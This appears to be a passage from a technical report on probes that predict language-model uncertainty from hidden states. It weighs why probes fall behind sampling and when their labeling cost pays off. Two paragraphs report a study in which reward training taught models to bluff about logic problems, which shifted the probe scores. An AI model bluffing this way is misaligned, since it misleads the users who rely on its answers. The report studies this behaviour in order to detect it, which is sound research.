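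The sampled entropy that beats the probe is a ten-sample estimate, with all the errors of the training labels, yet it reached 0.826 on TriviaQA. Noise on this scale therefore does not prevent an entropy from ranking answers well, and a probe can average over many questions, which a single estimate cannot. The Oxford student sometimes outscored its own teacher, which is at least consistent with such averaging. Random noise is thus unlikely to explain the whole gap, though these results provide little evidence about shared errors.

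**Missing information.** The accuracy probes of Phillips and colleagues help here, because they used the same kind of hidden state, the same logistic regression and the same 700 questions, and differed mainly in their labels (each probe also used its own best layer). The results for two models point in opposite directions:

| AUROC for detecting wrong answers | Sampled entropy | Entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
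| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 |
| Ministral 8B, MedicalQA | 0.772 | 0.539 | 0.569 |

For Qwen on TriviaQA, the hidden state contained enough information for a linear probe to beat sampling, and 700 questions were enough to train it. The entropy labels therefore limited the probe trained on them, but not necessarily because they were noisy. Many of Qwen's wrong answers had an entropy of 0. The accuracy probe could still separate some of these from the right answers, which a probe could not have learned to do even from perfect entropy labels.

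For Ministral on MedicalQA, both probes performed close to chance while sampling did well, so better entropy labels alone would probably not have made the probes match sampling. Either the information was not in the hidden state at the end of the question, or a linear probe trained on 700 examples could not extract it. Each of these figures has a standard error of 0.025 to 0.05, which is smaller than the main differences.

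Where the probe reads the state also matters. Kossen and colleagues found that hidden states predicted entropy better than two other sets of internal values from the same model. Srey and colleagues found that correctness probes generally did worse when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation than when it asked for a direct answer, and that longer reasoning restored part of the loss. A probe's failure at one position does not prove that the model lacks the information.

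**The probe may be too simple.** Srey and colleagues compared linear probes with two kinds of small neural network and found that the networks helped little when the features were strong, as hidden states are. The networks generally did worse on unfamiliar datasets. All these probes predicted correctness, so the comparison doesn't show whether a network would help an entropy probe.

Kossen and colleagues expected larger training sets to narrow the gap. Srey and colleagues saw the gains from more data level off early, which is evidence against this, at least for linear probes on familiar questions. This evidence is weaker for larger networks and for probes for mixed tasks, which have more to learn.

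The cause appears to depend on the model and the task. Taking more samples is a reasonable remedy for label noise but does not help with the other three problems, so a developer should have some evidence that the labels are noisy before taking more.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to vary the number of sampled answers per question and retrain a hidden-state entropy probe on each set of labels. *Uncertainty Distillation* comes close, with an appendix on how the number of samples affects the confidence estimates, but it fine-tunes the language model to state its confidence instead of training a probe on the hidden states. It draws 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions in its main experiments and 1,000 answers per question in a smaller experiment.

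The closest design comes from robotics. *POKE* (2026) trains small student networks for a model that controls robots, using labels that average one or more noisy measurements of the same quantity. It collects eight measurements per camera frame once and reuses them, computing each label from the first few, so labels for the same frame differ only in how many measurements they average. It compares students by how often the robot succeeds and warns against comparing their scores on their own validation labels, because those scores are measured against different targets.

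The same design would work for entropy probes. A developer could draw 100 answers to each of 2,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, or 300,000 answers in all, and store one greedy hidden state per question. The first 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 answers to each training question would give six sets of training labels. Each resulting probe would be tested on how well it predicts entropy labels computed from all 100 answers to each test question, and on how well it predicts whether the greedy answer was correct. Recomputing the threshold for each set of labels would remove any uniform bias that a fixed threshold would leave in, so running both versions would show how much of the harm comes from the threshold alone.

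Training on random subsets of 250, 500 and 1,000 questions would settle the budget question using the same sampled answers, and adding a small neural network would test whether the linear probe is too simple. If probes trained on 100-sample labels clearly beat those trained on ten-sample labels, label noise is part of the gap. If the score is still rising at 2,000 questions, the training set is too small. If neither more samples nor more questions help, and the network does no better than the linear probe, the most likely remaining explanation is that the stored hidden state lacks the information. The developer could check this by storing states from other tokens and layers during the same run.

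## Whether the sampling cost is paid only once

A probe can save compute because the developer samples answers only to make the training labels, and scoring each later query then takes almost no compute. Whether it saves any overall depends on how many queries arrive before the probe needs new labels.

### The bill for one set of labels

Labeling Q questions with N answers each takes Q × N sampled answers. Grouping the answers by meaning takes up to N(N − 1) entailment calls per question, because N answers make N(N − 1)/2 pairs and the entailment model checks each pair in both directions. Two thousand questions with ten answers each therefore require 20,000 answers and at most 180,000 calls. The greedy algorithm reaches that maximum only when all ten answers to every question differ in meaning. When all ten agree, it makes nine comparisons, or 18 calls, so 2,000 such questions would take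 36,000 calls.

The original recipe also generates one greedy answer per question, but a probe that reads the last token of the question does not need that answer.

For short answers, the entailment calls take little compute because DeBERTa is a small model. Kossen and colleagues grouped long answers with GPT-3.5 instead, and each call had to include two answers and an instruction, probably around 100 tokens in all. With up to nine calls per sampled answer, GPT-3.5 may process 900 input tokens for every 25 or so tokens the main model generates. Input tokens cost less than output tokens, but grouping can still be a large part of the total cost.

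Fitting the probe adds very little, since an ordinary CPU is enough for a logistic regression.

Kossen and colleagues estimate that the experiments in their paper took about 300 GPU-hours and 310 CPU-hours. This covers six combinations of model and answer length on four datasets, including the test questions and the sampling methods they compared against. That averages 12.5 GPU-hours per combination and dataset, only part of which went to labeling the training questions. The 70-billion-parameter models needed two A100 GPUs, so they probably account for most of the total. The estimate counts only finished runs that the team tracked, and it excludes the computation for the OpenAI models that grouped and graded the long answers, because those ran on OpenAI's machines.

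### When the probe becomes cheaper than sampling

The probe breaks even after

m = (cost of labels and training) / (cost of sampling per query − cost of the probe per query)

queries. If only sampled answers count and the probe itself is free, this becomes

m = Q × N_train / N_deploy,

where N_train is the number of answers per training question and N_deploy is the number the developer would otherwise sample for each user query. With ten answers in both places, the break-even point is simply the number of training questions, here 2,000. Including the greedy answers raises it to 2,200.

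| Training questions | Answers per training question | Answers per query without a probe | Break-even (queries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 5 | 4,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 10 | 12,800 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 20,000 |

A busy service receives 20,000 queries very quickly, so a probe there would soon save more compute than its training labels took, even with 100 answers sampled per question. An internal tool with 30 queries a day would need almost two years to receive that many.

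In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) did this accounting for a different kind of sampling. They label an image with the class that a classifier most often assigns to copies of it with random noise added. The task is to certify that no change smaller than a certain size, random or deliberate, will alter that label. This normally requires classifying thousands of noisy copies of every image, but they trained a network to predict the outcome in one pass. Their total includes the computation needed to make the training targets, train the network and run it.

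The network broke even with sampling 10,000 noisy copies per image after about 60,000 queries on FashionMNIST, 50,000 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet. These counts match the usual sizes of the four training sets, as the simple formula predicts when training and deployment use the same number of samples.

The break-even point comes later when the alternative method needs fewer samples. On CIFAR-10, two adaptive methods needed only 5,883 and 7,281 noisy copies per image on average, and Park and colleagues put the break-even points at about 210,000 and 180,000 queries. A delay is expected, but its size is odd. The simple formula gives about 85,000 and 69,000, and building the network should take the same amount of computation whichever method it is compared with.

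Counting answers also ignores when the developer needs them. The developer can sample training answers in large batches at quiet times, so each may cost less than a live answer. And a developer whose users cannot wait for ten answers may want a probe even if it never recovers its training cost.

### What forces a developer to relabel

Park and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed classifier, a fixed noise level and a fixed type of input. An entropy probe depends on similar conditions, and several common changes break them:

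| Change | What happens to the old labels | New sampling needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version or further fine-tuning | They describe the old model | All questions, if the probe no longer works |
| New subject or language | They stay correct but may not cover the new questions | Questions from the new area |
| New system prompt or answer format | The answers and the hidden states may both change | All questions, if the probe no longer works |
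| New temperature or top-p | They describe the old sampler | All questions, if the label should match the new sampler |
| New entailment model, entropy formula or threshold | The developer can recompute them | None, if the developer kept the answers |

A new language can also require a different entailment model.

If the developer relabels everything R times, the break-even point becomes

m = (R + 1) × Q × N_train / N_deploy.

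A model that changes every month needs twelve sets of labels a year. With the standard settings, the probe then breaks even only if each version of the model answers at least 2,000 queries before it is replaced. That is 24,000 queries a year, or about 66 a day.

Fine-tuned copies multiply the sampling in the same way. A company that fine-tunes a separate model for each of 1,000 customers would need 20 million sampled answers to label training data for every model's probe. For a customer who sends only 500 queries, the probe would never save as many sampled answers as its training required. It therefore matters a great deal whether one probe can work for several versions of a model.

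### Whether probes survive model updates

A probe may still work after a model update makes some of its training labels wrong. If the update teaches the model a fact, the old "high" uncertainty label for that question is wrong, but the hidden state may change too, and the old probe may correctly give it a lower score. When Kossen and colleagues added a helpful passage to each question, the probe's scores similarly fell without any retraining. A model update is a harder test than an added passage, because it may also change how the hidden state represents uncertainty.

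The most encouraging evidence comes from probes for harmful requests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on another model's reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 across two test sets.

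This shows that a linear probe can still read a hidden state after a large update. But "How can I kill a Python process?" is harmless whichever model receives it, while the entropy of an answer depends on the model. The probes also respond partly to alarming wording, since they flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were not. That wording stays the same when the model changes, which makes a harmfulness probe easier to transfer.

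*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) is closer to the question because its probes predict whether a model will get a task right. A probe trained on Apertus-8B after 400,000 steps of pretraining still had an AUROC of 0.74 at the final checkpoint, after 2,627,000 steps. The paper concludes that the link between hidden states and correctness does not depend on the specific weights, which seems too strong. Hard questions tend to stay hard throughout pretraining, so a probe that detects difficulty could do well at both checkpoints without measuring the model's own uncertainty.

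A probe fared worse under reinforcement learning in Ravulapalli and Chadha's *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). Their prompts pair several names with tasks, add distracting text and then ask for one name's task, which the probe has to read from the hidden state. As the model trained on coding problems, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With the probe refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. Another measurement in the same study found no clear decline in refitted probes. The paper also cites a study by Duan, which found that updates resembling fine-tuning make frozen probes outdated, while quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) does not.

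Sometimes a probe still ranks cases well but needs a new cutoff, which takes far fewer labels to set than training a probe. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models with rewards that could teach them to bluff about logic problems. A probe fitted before this training still had an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.99 afterward, but its scores had shifted past the old cutoff. A system that declines to answer above a fixed score would then make many wrong decisions despite the high AUROC.

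New labels cannot help if the update removes the information the probe needs. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) trained probes on reasoning models and concluded that post-training can erase uncertainty about the model's own answers from the hidden states. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a milder loss with probes that predict who wrote a text. In four of six model families, probes trained and tested on the same version of a model did worse after post-training at the last position of the prompt. This loss is worrying because entropy probes often read the last token too.

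Fine-tuning can also improve the methods that probes compete with, which sample several answers. Hu and colleagues found that these methods improved almost everywhere after small fine-tuning updates, while linear correctness probes improved on TriviaQA, got worse on NQ Open and varied by model on SQuAD.

None of these studies tests whether an entropy probe still works after a model update, so a developer should check the old probe before relying on it or relabeling everything. A reasonable check is to draw ten new answers to each of 200 questions, compute new labels and test the old probe on them. This takes 2,000 answers, a tenth of a full set. If half the labels are "high" and the AUROC is 0.8, its standard error is about 0.03, so the check will detect a large drop but not a small one. The developer can also use these answers to reset the cutoff.

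Checking the probe after each update, and relabeling only when it fails, could save many sampled answers. Suppose a model has eleven updates in a year and the probe fails after three of them. The first set of labels takes 20,000 answers, the eleven checks take 22,000, and completing three new sets takes 54,000. The total is 96,000 answers, compared with 240,000 for a new set after every update, and the break-even point falls from 24,000 queries to 9,600.

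### Reasoning traces and agent runs

The cost of sampling grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens the model processes. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* gives the cost per question as

S × (T_pre + T_gen) × C,

plus the cost of grouping, where S is the number of samples, T_pre and T_gen are the lengths of the prompt and the answer, and C is the cost of one token. This slightly overstates the cost of long prompts, because software can process a prompt once and reuse the result for every sample.

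The table shows what 20,000 samples might cost. The first two rows use the answer lengths from the original study. The lengths in the other rows and the price of $10 per million generated tokens are assumptions for illustration.

| Type of answer | Tokens per sample | Tokens for 20,000 samples | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few words | 4 | 80,000 | $0.80 |
| One sentence | 25 | 500,000 | $5 |
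| Reasoning trace | 5,000 | 100 million | $1,000 |
| Agent run | 20,000 | 400 million | $4,000 |

The break-even point is still 2,000 queries in every row, because longer answers make sampling at deployment more expensive by the same factor. But the developer loses more if the model changes before that point. Replacing a model after 500 queries wastes 60 cents' worth of short answers or $3,000 worth of agent runs. Grouping is relatively cheap for reasoning models because the entailment model only needs to compare the final answers.

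This table leaves out some of the costs of sampling from agents. An agent rereads its growing history at every step, so six steps that each add 2,000 tokens can mean processing 42,000 tokens instead of 12,000 unless the software stores earlier results. Search engines and other tools may charge for each call. An agent that sends emails or buys things cannot simply repeat a task ten times, so the developer has to build a safe copy of its environment first. If the agent searches the web, changes in the search results can change its answers, so the labels may go out of date even though the model is the same.

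### Cheaper ways to get the samples

Some developers already have many sampled answers from reinforcement learning, because common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO generate several attempts (called rollouts) at each training prompt. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* argues that if these rollouts are reused, labeling adds little computation, even for very large models.

The main problem is that the model changes throughout this training, so many rollouts come from earlier versions of it. These versions can differ widely. In one setting tested by Bottman and Oblomkov, the share of underivable logic problems that the model correctly called underivable fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered to between 20% and 47% by step 160. Labels from the low point would be out of date by then. Bottman and Oblomkov chose rewards that put the model near the point where it starts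 to bluff, so ordinary training may change the model less. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning had hardly changed the hidden states of the available checkpoints.

Rollouts have other limits. Bottman and Oblomkov used eight per prompt, fewer than the usual ten. The prompts are often mathematics or code, while a probe may have to work on factual questions. Training also makes the model better at these prompts, so its entropy on them may be lower than on new questions of the same kind. Using rollouts only from the last steps, with hidden states from the final model, would avoid the worst mismatch between the rollouts and that model. A developer who downloads a finished open model usually has no rollouts to reuse.

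Sampled answers often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". Gao and colleagues store the tokens of each finished answer and the model's scores for each next token. When a new answer starts with the same tokens, the software draws the next token from the stored scores instead of running the model again. The same preceding text always gives the same scores, so this doesn't change the distribution of answers.

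For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, this exact form of reuse skipped the computation for 56.9% of tokens, which could make sampling at most 2.3 times faster. The full method skipped 66.8% and cut the time on one H100 GPU from 1,778 to 627 seconds, apparently for all 400 test questions. Even without the method, 2,000 questions would take only about two and a half hours.

The full method gains extra speed by making some token choices less random, which changes the entropy that the labels measure. The exact form is therefore better for labeling. It probably helps much less with reasoning traces, which soon diverge and leave no shared beginning to reuse. Storing the earlier answers also takes more memory.

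The adaptive method of Ciosek and colleagues, which varies the number of samples per question, needed 59% as many samples for the same detection quality. If the same saving applied to labeling, 2,000 questions would take 11,800 answers instead of 20,000. But estimating the method's prior could take 20,000 answers, more than the 8,200 saved. The method would reduce the total only if the same prior served several rounds of labeling.

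Faster decoding and adaptive sampling reduce the developer's costs, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of queries the probe needs to break even, because the developer could use them for live queries too. If training and live sampling both cost half as much, the probe still needs 2,000 queries. If only live sampling becomes adaptive, at 5.9 answers per query, the probe needs about 3,400. Free rollouts do reduce the number of queries needed, because they lower only the cost of training.

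### How correctness labels compare

With an answer key, training an accuracy probe takes one sampled answer and one check per question. For 2,000 questions, that is 2,000 answers, a tenth of the 20,000 needed for entropy labels. Without a key, someone has to write the reference answers. At two minutes per question, this would take an expert about 67 hours, and that time would cost far more than generating 20,000 short samples.

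A model can do some of the expert's work. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) used training data from long texts whose facts Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, had checked with web searches. This saves expert time but requires searches and calls to a strong model, which can make mistakes.

A developer can reuse an answer key when the model changes, because the correct answer to a factual question usually stays the same. Each new version then requires only 2,000 new answers, while entropy labels require another 20,000. For short answers this saves a few cents per version, which never covers the expert's time. For reasoning traces at the assumed price, it saves $900 per version. If the expert charges $50 an hour, the key costs about $3,300, and the savings cover that by the fourth set of labels. The key can be reused only for questions with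 a fixed reference answer, because a long text from a new model contains new claims that someone has to check.

### Cheaper, but not the same product

All these break-even points assume that the probe and sampling are interchangeable, but sampling at deployment usually detects errors better. It may be fairer to compare the probe with a sampling method that performs about as well as the probe and needs less compute than full sampling. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy from only two extra answers in Cao and colleagues' experiments did about as well as, or better than, entropy probes in the two Oxford studies. This comparison is rough because the models differ. If sampling uses only two extra answers, the break-even point rises from 2,000 queries to 10,000.

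The value of a caught error also matters. Suppose a model gets 20% of queries wrong, and sampling catches five percentage points more of these errors than the probe at the same false alarm rate. Sampling then catches one more error per 100 queries but requires 1,000 extra answers. For short trivia questions, those answers cost a few cents, which is probably worth paying if anyone relies on the result. For agent runs, they would cost $200 at the assumed price.

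A developer can also combine the two methods by running the probe on every query and sampling ten answers only for the tenth of queries where its score is least clear. This adds an average of one answer per query, nine fewer than sampling ten for every query, so the break-even point is about 2,200 queries. Sampling another 1% of queries at random would add 0.1 answers per query and provide 200 newly labeled questions for every 20,000 queries. Because the questions come from real users and the answers from the current model, they could also reveal when the probe has stopped working.
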